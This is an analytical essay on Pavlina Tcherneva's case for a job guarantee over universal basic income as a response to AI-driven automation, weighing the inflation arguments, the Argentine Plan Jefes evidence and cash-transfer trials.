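# Pavlina Tcherneva's critique of universal basic income as a response to automation

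## Tcherneva, the two proposals and the automation debate

Pavlina R. Tcherneva is a macroeconomist, a professor at Bard College in New York State and the president of the college's Levy Economics Institute. Most of her work concerns the job guarantee, a proposal that the government offer a paid public job to anyone who wants one. She is also a long-standing critic of a rival proposal, universal basic income, under which the government would send everyone regular cash whether or not they work. Both are meant to protect people who cannot count on a wage. Fear of automation has made the choice between them more important, because several technology industry leaders have presented basic income, or something close to it, as the way to support people whose jobs machines take over. Tcherneva thinks it would be a mistake to use basic income for this purpose.

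Tcherneva's first paper on public employment, a mathematical model of full employment and stable prices, dates from June 1996, when supporters called the scheme the employer of last resort. She joined the Levy Institute a year later as a forecasting fellow, according to the Levy Economics Institute's *The Levy Institute Welcomes Pavlina R. Tcherneva as Incoming President*, and eventually succeeded Dimitri Papadimitriou, who had run it for thirty-eight years. During the economic crisis of the early 2000s, Argentina's government set up Plan Jefes y Jefas, a jobs program modeled on the proposal that she and her colleagues had developed in the United States.

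Studying that program changed her view of what a job guarantee is for, and she now defends a more ambitious version than the one in her early papers. In *After the Wreckage*, Tcherneva (2026) recalls that the idea first appealed to her as a way to steady the economy through booms and recessions. She now wants a permanent reform that sets the standard for pay and conditions everywhere, and she no longer says that the program should be as small as possible.

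### Who gets what, and on what condition

A basic income goes to every individual, at regular intervals, in cash. In *AI Is Reshaping Work. Economic Security Must Evolve Too*, an article for the Basic Income Earth Network, Mureithi (2026) stresses that it comes without conditions, regardless of employment or wealth. A surgeon and a cleaner receive the same amount, and a person who turns down every job offer keeps the payment. The definition does not specify the size of the payment or how to fund it. In a national scheme the government would normally pay, and administration is simple because an agency needs only a list of residents and a way to send them money. Payments in trials have usually been no more than about $1,000 a month. The New Republic's *The Left-Wing Policy That AI Evangelists Suddenly Love* (2025) points out that this is too little to replace a job.

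The job guarantee needs more administration than a basic income, and Tcherneva (2018) gives a blueprint for it in *The Job Guarantee*. The program would have to provide a full-time or part-time job to anyone of legal working age who asked for one, at $15 an hour plus benefits. People who did not turn up would not get paid, and a project could dismiss someone for not performing, but only after mentoring and an attempt to find a better match. The federal government would fund the program through the Department of Labor, while municipalities, nonprofits, cooperatives and social enterprises would do the hiring. Local unemployment offices would keep a "Community Jobs Bank" of approved projects ready to take people at short notice, such as flood control, after-school programs, care for the elderly and clearing vacant lots.

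Tcherneva distinguishes her plan from workfare, which makes people work for benefits they already receive. Nobody has to enroll, and a laid-off worker could draw unemployment insurance first and take a public job later. She has since added to the offer, and her 2026 version includes Medicare, Social Security, free public childcare and paid leave that starts at two weeks and grows with experience.

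A job guarantee pays nothing to people who cannot work or do not want to. Tcherneva accepts this and would support them through other programs, including larger Social Security and disability benefits, an earlier retirement age, and a universal child allowance. Some of these provide cash without requiring work, so her objection to basic income is narrower than it can sound. She objects to cash as the main answer for people who want a job and cannot find one.

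### The NAIRU and "guaranteed unemployment"

In Tcherneva's view, most governments already have a policy on how many people should be out of work, even if they do not describe it that way. The policy is based on the NAIRU, the non-accelerating inflation rate of unemployment. According to this theory, when few people are looking for work, employers have to bid up wages to fill jobs. They raise prices to cover the cost, workers then ask for higher wages to keep up, and inflation accelerates. The NAIRU is the unemployment rate at which this process stops. The Bureau of Labor Statistics, in a review of Tcherneva's 2020 book *The Case for a Job Guarantee*, calls it a "hypothesized amount". Economists have to estimate it because nobody can observe it directly. A central bank that believes unemployment has fallen below this rate raises interest rates, which slows spending and hiring.

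Tcherneva denies that the evidence supports any such natural rate. In the 2018 blueprint, she describes the NAIRU as a benchmark by which the government chooses to keep part of the population in involuntary unemployment. In *Guaranteeing Employment During the Pandemic and Beyond*, Tcherneva (2020) used the phrase "a world of guaranteed unemployment" more narrowly, to describe the American response to COVID-19, which relied on loans to firms and cash for families while the economy lost 30 million jobs in six weeks. By her calculation, the $2.2 trillion in the CARES Act, the main relief law, would have covered every wage in the country for three months. She argued that cash helped families get by but did not create jobs for them to go back to. She now makes a similar criticism of basic income.

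"Guaranteed" is a loaded word here. Economists who use the NAIRU mostly regard it as a limit they would like to see lower, not as something anyone chose. They would agree with Tcherneva that central banks accept some extra unemployment to slow inflation, but they could still doubt that her alternative would work as well. She proposes a buffer stock of public employees, a workforce that grows in recessions and shrinks in booms. Keeping people jobless to control inflation is a choice, and a bad one, if this workforce would hold prices steady instead. If it would not, the unemployment is a consequence of keeping prices stable, and it is unfair to call it a policy of guaranteed unemployment.

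### Why she does not call basic income unaffordable

The most common objection to basic income is that it costs too much. Tcherneva cannot make this objection, and does not want to, because of the theory of money she works from.

Modern Monetary Theory, or MMT, starts with a government that issues its own currency. A household must obtain dollars before it can spend them, but the federal government creates dollars when it spends, and people want them in part because they owe taxes in them. Tcherneva, interviewed by Gingerich and Simpson in *The Job Guarantee & Social Justice*, concluded that such a government cannot run out of financial resources "just as a matter of logic". It can run out of real resources, such as nurses, electricians and building materials, and if it tries to buy more than the economy can produce, prices rise. The argument does not apply to a US state or a country in the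 euro area, which must raise money before spending it. That helps explain why Tcherneva has the federal government fund the jobs while localities run them. Many economists reject the policies that MMT's supporters draw from the theory, though few would deny that the federal government can always create the dollars it owes.

In a 2003 working paper, Tcherneva cited estimates of about $2 trillion a year for an American basic income and about a tenth of that for a public jobs program. The first figure was more than a sixth of US GDP, then around $11.5 trillion. Tcherneva set the comparison aside because, she argued, a government that issues its own currency can afford either program. In *Universal assurances in the public interest*, Tcherneva (2006) argued more generally that funding does not "operationally" constrain either policy, but that the two have very different effects on the economy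 depending on their design. The gross figure would be a poor guide in any case, because many recipients of a universal payment would pay some or all of it back in tax.

Tcherneva's 2018 blueprint for her own plan puts direct spending at 1.3 to 2.4 percent of GDP, or 0.8 to 2 percent after savings elsewhere, for a program that starts with 11 to 16 million workers. It assumes benefits worth 20 percent of wages and materials worth 25 percent of labor costs. Those numbers look low. If everyone worked full-time all year at $15 an hour, the same assumptions would give about $515 billion for 11 million people and $750 billion for 16 million, or roughly 2.5 to 3.6 percent of GDP in 2018. To reach the published range, many participants would have to work part-time or GDP would have to be larger. Even the higher figures are far below the 2003 estimate for basic income. But this comparison proves little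 on Tcherneva's own premises, and she calls the financial cost "rather meaningless" until it is weighed against the social benefits.

### How automation brought basic income back

Basic income is a much older idea than artificial intelligence, and Switzerland held a national vote on it in 2016. That same year Sam Altman, now the chief executive of OpenAI, announced that he would help fund a study of it. He wrote that he was fairly confident some version would arrive nationally as technology eliminated traditional jobs and created great wealth. The study, run by OpenResearch, gave about 1,000 low-income Americans $1,000 a month for three years. Mureithi reports that they worked 1.3 to 1.4 hours a week less than a control group and spent more than half of their extra spending on essentials such as food, housing and transport. These results are useful evidence of what a modest payment does for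 people in an economy that still has jobs, but they provide little evidence about an economy without them.

Altman has since changed his mind about the form of the payment. In 2021 he proposed that every company above a certain size pay 2.5 percent of its market value each year into a fund, which would send money to all Americans. The Algorithm, a newsletter of MIT Technology Review, describes that plan as a more radical version of his present one. In the spring of 2026 he said that he believed in basic income less than he once had. Nicolle Weeks quotes him as saying that a fixed cash payment "does not get at what we're really going to need". He now prefers "collective ownership" of computing power, company shares or something else.

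OpenAI's policy paper of April 2026, *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age*, takes the same approach. It proposes a public wealth fund, seeded partly by AI companies, that would give citizens a stake in the growth AI brings. Its other ideas include taxes on automated labor and trials of a 32-hour week (The Next Web, 2026). It also proposes that the government rely more on "capital-based revenues", such as higher taxes on corporate income and on capital gains at the top (quoted in Fortune, 2026).

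Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and the AI company xAI, has moved in the opposite direction, toward larger payments. In 2024 he predicted that AI would leave no job that anyone needed to do, and that society would have "universal high income" instead of a basic one. In mid-April 2026 he made this a policy proposal, writing on X that checks from the federal government are "the best way to deal with unemployment caused by AI" (quoted in The Washington Times, 2026). He added that there would be no inflation, because AI and robots would produce goods and services far in excess of the growth in the money supply. In *What Elon Musk Gets Right and Wrong About Universal Basic Income*, Widerquist (2026) grants that this could happen but calls the prediction "wishful thinking".

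Tcherneva's critique applies most directly to Musk's plan, which differs from a basic income only in size. Altman's plan is funded differently and gives people a claim on capital, which a monthly check does not. But a dividend from a wealth fund would still provide income without providing a job to people who want one.

### Jobs and AI in late 2026

Mass unemployment has not arrived. The US unemployment rate was 4.0 percent in November 2026, though hiring had stalled and payrolls fell by 6,000, HRD America reported in *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs*. Goldman Sachs counts 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, according to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). That is a small number, even allowing for firms that don't disclose their reasons, because American employers lay off or dismiss well over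 a million people in an ordinary month. Goldman also estimates that construction employment tied to data centers is 319,000 jobs above its trend.

Young workers are the most likely exception. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (August 2026), found employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the most AI-exposed jobs 19 percent below that of their peers. The Banque de France reported in October 2026 that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but found no drop in total headcount. A Statistics Canada study, covered by Head Topics in November, found no broad sign that AI had cut hiring substantially, and youth hiring there also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI. AI may be affecting entry-level hiring in some careers, but the case for a universal remedy, whether cash or jobs,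 still rests mostly on a forecast.

### Lost income or lost work

Suppose the forecast is right, and a 24-year-old paralegal loses her job to an AI system. Whether a basic income or Tcherneva's public job would help her more depends on what she has lost. A basic income at the level of the American trials would pay her $12,000 a year and leave her free to retrain or look after a parent. The public job, at $15 an hour, would pay about $31,000 a year before benefits for full-time work.

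If automation chiefly deprives people of purchasing power, cash replaces it directly. The futurist Martin Ford, whom Mureithi cites, argues that once wages stop giving consumers money to spend, something else must, or businesses will run short of customers. Ioana Marinescu, an economist at the University of Pennsylvania, told Fortune (2026) that basic income could be a pragmatic response because nobody knows how many people AI will put out of work, or for how long. Unemployment insurance requires a work history, which young people may not have.

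But a job provides more than pay. The sociologist Alondra Nelson, who helped draft the Biden administration's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, told The New Republic that people build community and identity through work, and that giving them money does not replace either. Musk partly concedes this. Fortune (2026) reported in January that he had warned that a society of high universal incomes might face a deeper crisis of meaning, "because it means that your job won't matter".

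*Basic Income and the Right to Work*, a Keynesian comparison of the two policies, argues that they differ because only a job guarantee preserves the link between employment and income. Tcherneva wants to preserve that link for everyone who wants a job, with other benefits for those who cannot work, and she denies that automation makes joblessness inevitable. She and the advocates of basic income disagree about whether a response to automation has to replace people's lost income, their lost work, or both.

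## 2003 to 2012: inflation and the value of money

Tcherneva's early case against basic income was mostly about prices. In *Can Basic Income and Job Guarantees Deliver on Their Promises* (2005), she and L. Randall Wray, one of the main developers of MMT, argued that paying everyone enough to live on would destroy the currency's value and hurt the poor most. If they are right, basic income cannot even replace lost income, which is what its supporters are most confident it can do.

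### What a peso is worth

MMT holds that taxes make people want a government's currency. Tcherneva adds that the currency is worth whatever people must do to get it. Her example in the 2003 working paper was Argentina's Plan Jefes y Jefas, which paid 150 pesos a month for about 20 hours of work a week. That is roughly 2 pesos an hour, so a peso was worth about half an hour of labor. Paying 300 pesos for the same hours would have halved the peso's value to fifteen minutes of labor, and paying 75 would have doubled it to an hour.

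To see where taxes come in, suppose that every household owes the government 100 pesos. (This tax is only an illustration.)

| What the government offers | Work needed to pay a 100-peso tax |
|---|---|
| A job at 1 peso an hour | 100 hours |
| A job at 2 pesos an hour | 50 hours |
| A job at 4 pesos an hour | 25 hours |
| A basic income of 100 pesos or more | None |

Tcherneva objects that if the government gives people the money for their taxes, they no longer have to do anything to get it, and she concludes that the currency will lose its value. She and Wray illustrated this in dollars. If a public job pays $10 an hour, a dollar is worth six minutes of work. If everyone gets $20,000 a year for nothing, they wrote, a dollar is worth the labor of fetching and opening the envelope it comes in, divided by 20,000. If that labor takes a minute, a dollar is worth three thousandths of a second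 of work.

This arithmetic does not work because Tcherneva and Wray were concerned with the value of a dollar "on the margin", which means what a person must do to get one more. A person who opens the envelope gets $20,000, but earning the next dollar takes as much work as it did before. In *What Are the Relative Macroeconomic Merits and Environmental Impacts* (2007), Tcherneva described basic income as currency "supplied on demand to all". Dollars given out on demand would soon be worthless, but a basic income is a fixed sum.

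The tax can also rise with the grant. If every household gets 100 pesos and owes 200, it must still earn 100 pesos, which takes 50 hours at 2 pesos an hour. A real scheme would not use a flat charge, because that would take the grant back from everyone. It would probably tax income, and people can avoid an income tax by not earning income. *Currency Viability In a Pure Income Tax Regime With a Basic Income*, a post on the economics blog heteconomist, accepts that this weakens the demand for currency. But the demand would disappear only if everybody were content to live on the grant, and most people want much more. The post also cites MMT economists' own finding that poor Argentines preferred a job to an income without one. People with that preference are unlikely to stop working because they receive a grant.

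### A fixed wage and a floating workforce

Governments have long used buffer stocks to steady the prices of commodities such as grain. They buy at a set price during a glut and sell during a shortage. Under a job guarantee, the government does this with labor, fixing the wage and letting the number of workers vary.

When private firms lay people off in a recession, some of those workers take public jobs, so government spending rises and supports demand. When business recovers, firms hire them back by offering a little more than the public wage, and spending falls. Tcherneva argued in 2007 that this would keep the deficit at the right size without anyone having to forecast it. The program would also hire "off the bottom", taking people no employer wanted, whereas military spending and similar stimulus compete for workers who are already in demand.

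Tcherneva says that a job guarantee, unlike basic income, is countercyclical. If the program employed 6 million people in a boom and 9 million in a recession, at $20,000 each, spending would rise from $120 billion to $180 billion just when the economy needed it, without a vote in Congress. A uniform basic income would cost the same in both years.

She is right about the payment alone, but the taxes that go with it change the result. Tcherneva and Wray cite a proposal by the economist Charles Clark for an American basic income of $9,359 with a flat income tax of 35.2 percent. A worker who earns $50,000 would pay $17,600 in tax and get $9,359 back, for a net payment of $8,241 to the government. If she lost her job, she would pay no income tax and keep the grant. That change of $17,600 in her favor would support spending in a recession. Progressive tax rates would make the change larger for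 people on high pay. Abba Lerner, the economist from whom Tcherneva takes the idea of keeping spending at the "right" level, himself favored a universal "social dividend" to steady the economy.

The job guarantee still has an advantage, because it employs people directly, while a grant creates jobs only if its recipients' spending leads firms to hire. It is less certain that the guarantee would also hold down inflation. A pool of people in basic public jobs does not help a hospital that is short of nurses, so the hospital may have to bid up nurses' pay. In Tax Research UK's *The job guarantee is not an MMT panacea* (2026), the British critic Richard Murphy objects more generally that supporters assume only a standing labor buffer can secure full employment, which is what they need to show.

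Argentina's Plan Jefes y Jefas employed about 13 percent of the labor force at its peak, but its results cannot settle the question because the program was open only to certain heads of household and began after the country's currency system had collapsed.

### How the spiral is supposed to work

The argument about what a dollar is worth is rather abstract, and Tcherneva also had a more ordinary argument about the labor market. In 2007 she took a basic income of $20,000 and set out what she thought would follow:

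1. People in bad jobs that pay about $20,000 leave, because they can now live without them.
2. Output falls, and employers raise wages to attract people back.
3. Employers raise prices to cover the higher wages.
4. The grant buys less, so the government increases it to maintain the promised standard of living.
5. More people leave work, and the process repeats.

In her account, taxes make things worse. As people leave work, tax revenue falls, and a government that wants to balance the program's budget has to raise tax rates. The higher rates reduce another group of workers' after-tax income to $20,000, and they leave too. She expected stagflation, with low employment and high prices. Some people would eventually have to return to the bad jobs they had left, because the grant would no longer support them.

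The first step of this argument is flawed because a $20,000 basic income does not remove the financial reason to keep a $20,000 job. A worker receives the grant whether or not she works, so she would have $40,000 before tax if she stayed and $20,000 if she left. Even under Clark's 35.2 percent tax, she would keep $12,960 of her wages. Some people would still quit, and others would cut their hours.

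Each round of price increases may also be smaller than the last. Suppose prices rise by 5 percent when the program starts, and each 1 percent that the government then adds to the grant raises prices by a further 0.4 percent. If the government fully compensates people for each increase, prices rise by another 2 percent, 0.8 percent, 0.32 percent and so on, and the total levels off at about 8.3 percent. Prices keep rising without limit only if each 1 percent added to the grant raises them by at least 1 percent. That could happen if the government promised people more goods than the economy could produce, since no amount of money would then be enough. Tcherneva's conclusion depends on how much each increase in the grant raises prices, which she did not estimate when she described the spiral.

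She and Wray also treated the two policies differently. They conceded that prices would rise only once if the government left the grant unchanged, but they assumed it would keep raising the grant because people could not otherwise live on it. They wanted the public wage to rise only occasionally, with no automatic link to prices. Yet they wanted this wage to provide a decent living too, and they accepted that consumer prices might rise faster than it did. They defined price stability as a constant value of money in terms of basic labor. This hides some of the problem, because a fixed public wage then nearly guarantees price stability by definition, whatever happens to the price of food.

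The job guarantee would also raise prices at the start. If private employers paid $6 an hour for basic labor and the government offered $10, they would have to match the government's wage. Tcherneva acknowledged in 2007 that both policies would cause a one-time jump in prices, but she expected only basic income to keep pushing them up.

### From "ambiguous" to "inherently inflationary"

In 2003, Tcherneva called the price effect of a basic income "ambiguous". Two years later, she and Wray wrote that a basic income had "an inherent highly inflationary bias", though they did not think an annual check for $100 would cause inflation. In their working paper of May 2005, they called the consequences for the currency "potentially disastrous" and wrote that the logical conclusion "could be" hyperinflation. They used more certain language in the version published that fall, Tcherneva and Wray (2005),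 *Common Goals—Different Solutions*, where they called the consequences "disastrous" and wrote that the conclusion "would be" hyperinflation.

By 2007 Tcherneva was calling basic income "inherently inflationary", but she had narrowed its definition to payments that covered a minimum standard of living. The stronger claim therefore applies to a $20,000 grant but doesn't settle whether smaller grants would cause inflation. Payments of $1,000 a month, the usual upper limit in trials, lie somewhere between the $20,000 grant and the harmless $100 check.

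New evidence behind the change is hard to find. Her view of how taxes would affect the spiral also reversed. In 2005 she and Wray thought that a progressive income tax would discourage work more than a flat one and could hasten hyperinflation. In 2007 she thought that people would leave work more slowly under a progressive tax. She cited no experiment for either position.

The 2007 paper still ends with a compromise, a plan to combine the two policies. The plan draws on the economist Anthony Atkinson's "participation income", a payment to people who do something useful for others. Able-bodied adults would have to do community work, but they could choose it or define it themselves, and artistic work could count. Argentina's program had started in a similar way. Households received their money at once, and many people did no work for it until local governments had approved enough projects,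 which took about four months.

The British economist Guy Standing wanted no such condition. In *Why a Basic Income Is Necessary for a Right to Work* (2012), he argued that people can have a right to work only if they already have a right to a basic income. He did not think that creating as many subordinate jobs as possible advanced the right to work, and he rejected a job guarantee as neither feasible nor desirable in a free society.

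In her reply, Tcherneva said that he had misdescribed the job guarantee and that basic income would destabilize the economy. She argued that basic income depends on the system it is meant to undermine. People can live on a grant only if others produce what they buy, and a grant that frees people from paid work may reduce that production. According to passages that readers quoted in *Pavlina R. Tcherneva and Neil Wilson on why a BIG won't do* (Mike Norman Economics, 2013), she expected "a mass exodus" from bad jobs and called a grant paid for with new money "inflationary and possibly hyperinflationary".

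One of those readers, Matt Franko, asked her to name the jobs and prove that people would leave them. Another, Tom Hickey, thought that many people in tightly managed, low-paid jobs would leave unless their wages rose. He expected a one-time rise in the price of some basic goods, such as food, as a result. That seems more likely than hyperinflation. Tcherneva still kept to her general position. In a 2014 list reposted by Real Progressives, she wrote that basic income does not deal with price stability.

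### Are the two policies equivalent?

The financial writer Frances Coppola thought economists were exaggerating the difference between a basic income and a job guarantee. In *Economic equivalence* (2013), on her blog Coppola Comment, she argued that both support demand by giving people money, so both can cause inflation. Wray's claim that only a basic income would cause inflation assumed that recipients would not work, but Coppola expected most of them to find something productive to do. That left the job guarantee's buffer stock as the main economic difference, and she did not believe it would work.

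She used MMT to argue against the job guarantee. If the government can always pay for useful work, she asked, why would it leave any undone until a recession? Schools need teaching assistants and old people need care in good years too. To keep a reserve of projects, the government would have to neglect work it could afford. She suspected that it would understaff public services and use the guaranteed workers as cheap labor. And if it trained them and let them design their own jobs, as some versions allow, the program would start to resemble a basic income.

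Tcherneva and Wray had already answered part of this in 2005. They suggested that some jobs could continue throughout the business cycle, with other projects kept "off the shelf" until more workers arrived. They also pointed out that the boom of the 1990s had left 6 million Americans officially unemployed, so the program would never be empty. This answer is reasonable, but it makes the buffer smaller, because the program can shrink less in a boom when more of its work has to continue. The permanent program that Tcherneva proposed in 2026 has more of this problem than her early one.

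Even so, "equivalent" is too strong. A job guarantee pays only people who take the jobs, and they do some work in return. A basic income of the same size per person goes to everyone, and without new taxes it would add far more to spending. Coppola recognized that either policy would need suitable monetary policy and perhaps countercyclical taxes. Their effects on inflation would not automatically be similar, but could be with those measures in place.

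### If machines make the goods

In Tcherneva's account, the spiral depends on people quitting their jobs, which means fewer goods to buy. Automation weakens this link between work and output. If an AI system has taken over a paralegal's work, the law firm produces as much as before without her. Paying her a basic income therefore does not reduce its output, whether or not she still has a job to quit. In the extreme case that Musk predicts, machines produce so much that the extra money need not raise prices at all.

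Tcherneva's spiral depends on taxes that discourage people from working, which a tax on company profits or capital gains does not do directly. In 2007 she objected to funding basic income with pollution taxes, because a tax that succeeds in reducing pollution also reduces its own revenue. A tax on automated labor could have the same flaw if it led firms to automate less. She also noted that Alaska's oil fund had never paid residents more than $2,000 a year, which is far too little to live on.

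Automation would also weaken Tcherneva's own anchor for the currency, a fixed wage. She called labor a "perfect benchmark" for prices because every other good requires it, directly or indirectly. The less labor goes into producing goods, the less useful a fixed wage is as a guide to what they should cost.

These arguments do not justify a large basic income in an economy that is only partly automated. AI may replace office workers while nursing homes still need people to lift and wash their residents. If a grant led care workers to quit, the savings from automating office work would not produce any more care, and the price of care would rise. Former office workers could take the care jobs, but they might need higher pay. Tcherneva's argument is strongest in this situation, where some goods are becoming cheap and others still depend on people willing to do hard, badly paid work.

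### What cash trials show about work and prices

In the OpenResearch trial, a guaranteed income reduced work but did not cause anything close to a mass exodus from jobs. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt et al., 2024) compared recipients in Texas and Illinois with 2,000 others chosen at random to get only $50 a month. The larger payment reduced labor market participation by 2 percentage points. Recipients worked a little over an hour less per week, and their partners cut their hours by about as much.

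But the recipients knew the money would stop after three years, so even those who would have quit work for a permanent income had good reason to keep working. The payment was also well below the $20,000 in Tcherneva's example. A thousand people spread across two states cannot change the wages employers have to offer, so the trial could not have set off the spiral she describes even if she was right about it.

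The best experiment on prices comes from rural Kenya. In *General Equilibrium Effects of Cash Transfers*, Egger and colleagues (2022) studied one-time payments of about $1,000 from the charity GiveDirectly to more than 10,500 poor households. They randomly selected which of 653 villages would take part, and concentrated the payments more in some areas than others to measure the effect on local markets. The money amounted to more than 15 percent of the local economy's annual output, but prices rose by only about 0.1 percent on average. Households that received nothing also spent more.

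A large injection of cash does not have to cause much inflation. Local businesses in Kenya seem to have had enough spare capacity to serve more customers without raising prices, and shops could bring in goods from elsewhere. The United States could not count on either if it paid every adult at a time of full employment. The Kenyan households also received a one-time transfer of $1,000, and few could have stopped working for good on that. Foreign donors funded it, so nobody there had to pay a new tax.

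## 2014 to 2018: unemployment and bad jobs

In January 2014 the journalist Matt Yglesias argued in Slate that the government should give money to people who cannot find jobs without making them do "make-work labor" to get it, and that sending checks would be less messy than organizing jobs. Tcherneva answered him on the economics blog New Economic Perspectives (2014) with sixteen reasons why he was wrong. Several repeat her argument that a basic income would cause inflation. The others would matter even if prices stayed stable, because they concern people who have some money but no job, or only a bad one.

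### What a check cannot buy

Tcherneva argued that a basic income has no mechanism for producing full employment. If a town has lost its main employer, a monthly check helps the residents pay their rent, but nobody has to hire them. She also doubted that the check would bring the town a clinic or a nursery. She asked why the market would solve these problems "just because people get cash" if it had not solved them already.

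One answer is that businesses avoid poor places partly because the people there have little to spend, so a basic income would probably bring more shops and some jobs in them. It is less likely to bring services that cost far more than the grant. In her interview with Gingerich and Simpson, Tcherneva asked whether recipients could buy health insurance or send a child to an expensive college. A payment of $1,000 a month would help pay for the insurance but cover very little of the cost of the college.

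She also warned that a basic income might give people a "false sense of security". They would live on it for a while, find it too little, and then look for better-paid work that did not exist. By then they would be harder to employ, because "unemployment breeds unemployability". This warning does not fit well with her inflation spiral, in which employers are so short of workers that they raise wages to get them back. A grant is unlikely to cause shortages of both workers and jobs in the same place at the same time. Her warning makes more sense in a recession, when a laid-off worker may find nobody hiring, with or without a grant.

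More recently, Tcherneva (2025), in *The Death of the Social Contract and the Enshittification of Jobs*, argued that joblessness has lasting effects on the unemployed and their families, including their children. She thinks Americans overlook this because food aid, unemployment insurance and working relatives hide the worst hardship. A basic income would reduce the harm from lost wages, but its effect on the other harms depends on how much a job gives people besides money. Tcherneva's main evidence on that question comes from Argentina.

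### The evidence from Plan Jefes

In 2002, Argentina's government opened Plan Jefes y Jefas to unemployed heads of households that included a child under 18, a disabled person or a pregnant woman. Tcherneva and Wray (2007), in *Public Employment and Women*, put spending on it and a smaller sister program at about 1 percent of GDP. At their peak in May 2003, the two programs had nearly two million participants. The Labor Ministry was surprised that 64 percent of the participants were women, and by 2005 the share was almost three-quarters. Most participants worked on community projects, such as small farms, public lunchrooms and the cleaning of public spaces.

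In the ministry's survey, 90 percent of participants were satisfied or very satisfied. When the ministry asked why, more of them mentioned learning, helping the community or the good working environment than mentioned having an income. In her reply to Yglesias, Tcherneva wrote that income was only "the fifth reason why the poor wanted to work!"

But the ministry had asked people why they were satisfied with the program, not why they wanted to work or whether they would have come without pay. The pay was also low, and four months after the program began, more than 95 percent of participating households were still below the poverty line. People may have needed the money more than anything else without naming it as what they liked about the job.

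Tcherneva (2012) also reports, in *What Do Poor Women Want?*, that every woman she and Wray interviewed wanted to work rather than receive a welfare check of the same amount. They did the interviews, which she calls an "informal" survey, during visits to project sites in August 2005, and they did not claim that the sites were a random sample. They mainly interviewed women who had stayed in the program. Under a basic income, the women would not have had to choose, because they could have kept the check and taken a job as well.

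Women's responses to a government offer of cash are better evidence. In October 2004 the government began to sort Jefes participants into "employable" and "unemployable", and it encouraged mothers in the second group to move to a welfare program called Plan Familias. Familias required no work and paid 185 pesos a month to a mother of two and up to 305 to a mother of six or more, compared with 150 under Jefes. In a pilot in the district of Ituzaingó, 94 percent of the people officials considered unemployable agreed to switch. In another pilot, in Santa Fé, fewer than half of those eligible did.

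Most of the eligible people in Santa Fé kept a job that paid less than welfare, while nearly everyone in Ituzaingó took the cash. These choices may not reflect what people wanted, since officials were pressing them to switch and some may not have understood or trusted the new program. Other researchers found that some women who had moved to Familias kept going to their old projects, although they no longer had to. These findings suggest that many, but not necessarily all, poor women valued the work for its own sake.

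The women who valued Jefes most had little schooling and had never held a formal job, or had worked only as domestic help. Participants with more education and experience were glad to be useful, but they did not consider Jefes "real work" and wanted their private-sector jobs back. A paralegal who loses her job to an AI system would probably have more in common with this second group.

Tcherneva considered Familias a step backward for women. The government tried to place men in private jobs, with wage subsidies for the first six months, while it sent women home with a check. That is a fair criticism of Familias, but the problem came from a rule that excluded nearly all men, whereas a basic income goes to both men and women.

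### A job compared with the same amount of cash

Surveys cannot easily show whether work is good for people apart from the pay, because unemployed people have less money than employed people and may also have been less healthy or less happy before they lost their jobs. In the 1930s, the researchers Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel studied Marienthal, an Austrian town that had lost its industry. One woman told them that the day she went back to the factory would be the happiest of her life, and "not only for the money". Her remark supports Tcherneva's view, but it does not show how she would have felt if she had received a full wage without a job.

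Hussam, Kelley and colleagues (2022), in *The Psychosocial Value of Employment*, ran an experiment that separates the effects of work from the effects of income. They recruited 745 Rohingya refugees in camps in Bangladesh and randomly assigned each block of the camps to one of three groups for eight weeks. People in the job group walked around their block four times a day and recorded what their neighbors were doing. They worked about two and a half hours a day, three days a week on average. Everyone also answered a short weekly survey, and the cash group's payment was officially for answering it.

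| Group | Weekly payment | Change in well-being compared with the control group |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 50 taka (about $0.60) | |
| Cash | 450 taka (about $5.30) | 0.06, not statistically significant |
| Job | 450 taka on average | 0.21 |

The well-being index combines measures of depression, stress, life satisfaction, self-worth, social contact, sense of control and stability. People with jobs were also 10 percentage points less likely to be depressed than the control group, and they did better on memory and arithmetic tests. After the eight weeks, the researchers offered them one more week of work. About 70 percent were willing to do it unpaid. About 55 percent would do so even if they could instead earn 200 taka, roughly the average participant's savings, by answering a brief survey.

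This is strong evidence that the same money can do much less for people when it comes without a job. But Bangladesh bars the refugees from formal employment, and only 11 percent of the sample had worked in the previous month. Most people who received a basic income in the United States would have a job already or could look for one. The work in the camps was also part-time and fairly light, for an employer who caused little stress. Hussam and colleagues warn against applying their results to other places and kinds of work. The experiment would be most relevant to an economy so automated that people who wanted work could not find any, because the refugees were in that position.

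The researchers also examined why the job was valuable, though the experiment could not settle this. They found little sign that its value came from social contact or service to the community, the benefits Tcherneva stresses. The clearest change was in how people saw their place in their families. Men ranked themselves higher when they had a job and lower when they received only cash, whereas women ranked themselves higher either way.

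If men felt worse about receiving cash because their families expected them to earn it, then the value of a job depends partly on custom, which can change. In *Basic Income and the Job Guarantee*, Stephens quotes the journalist Ezra Klein, who asked whether work has to be "our primary source of status". It probably does not, but customs change too slowly to help a man who loses his job this year.

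The evidence that public jobs make people more employable is weaker. Six weeks after the experiment, the refugees who had worked were no more likely to find a job than those who had received cash, although there were few jobs to find. In Argentina, women in the Jefes program moved into private jobs less often than men. They made up about 74 percent of participants in 2005 but only 34 percent of those who had gone on to private jobs. Tcherneva suggests that employers may have discriminated against them, or that some women preferred to work close to home.

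### Who can refuse a bad job

Most people who worry about their work have a job, and Tcherneva argues that a job guarantee would help them too. Suppose a warehouse pays $12 an hour, changes people's shifts every week and offers no sick pay. If its workers could take a public job at $15 an hour with regular hours and benefits, the warehouse would have to offer something similar or lose them. Tcherneva calls the program a "de facto regulator" because it would raise standards without inspectors or a new law for each improvement. In the interview with Gingerich and Simpson, she said it would put "firms' feet to the fire". She wanted to use it to spread health insurance and paid family leave, and perhaps a 35-hour week.

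This would work only if people could get the public jobs. Argentina closed Jefes to new applicants in 2003 and kept the program's wage at 150 pesos while raising the national minimum wage several times. Employers therefore had little to match. Even an open program would mainly improve jobs that are worse than the public one. A nurse who earns $35 an hour but works exhausting shifts would not gain much bargaining power from the offer of a public job at $15 an hour.

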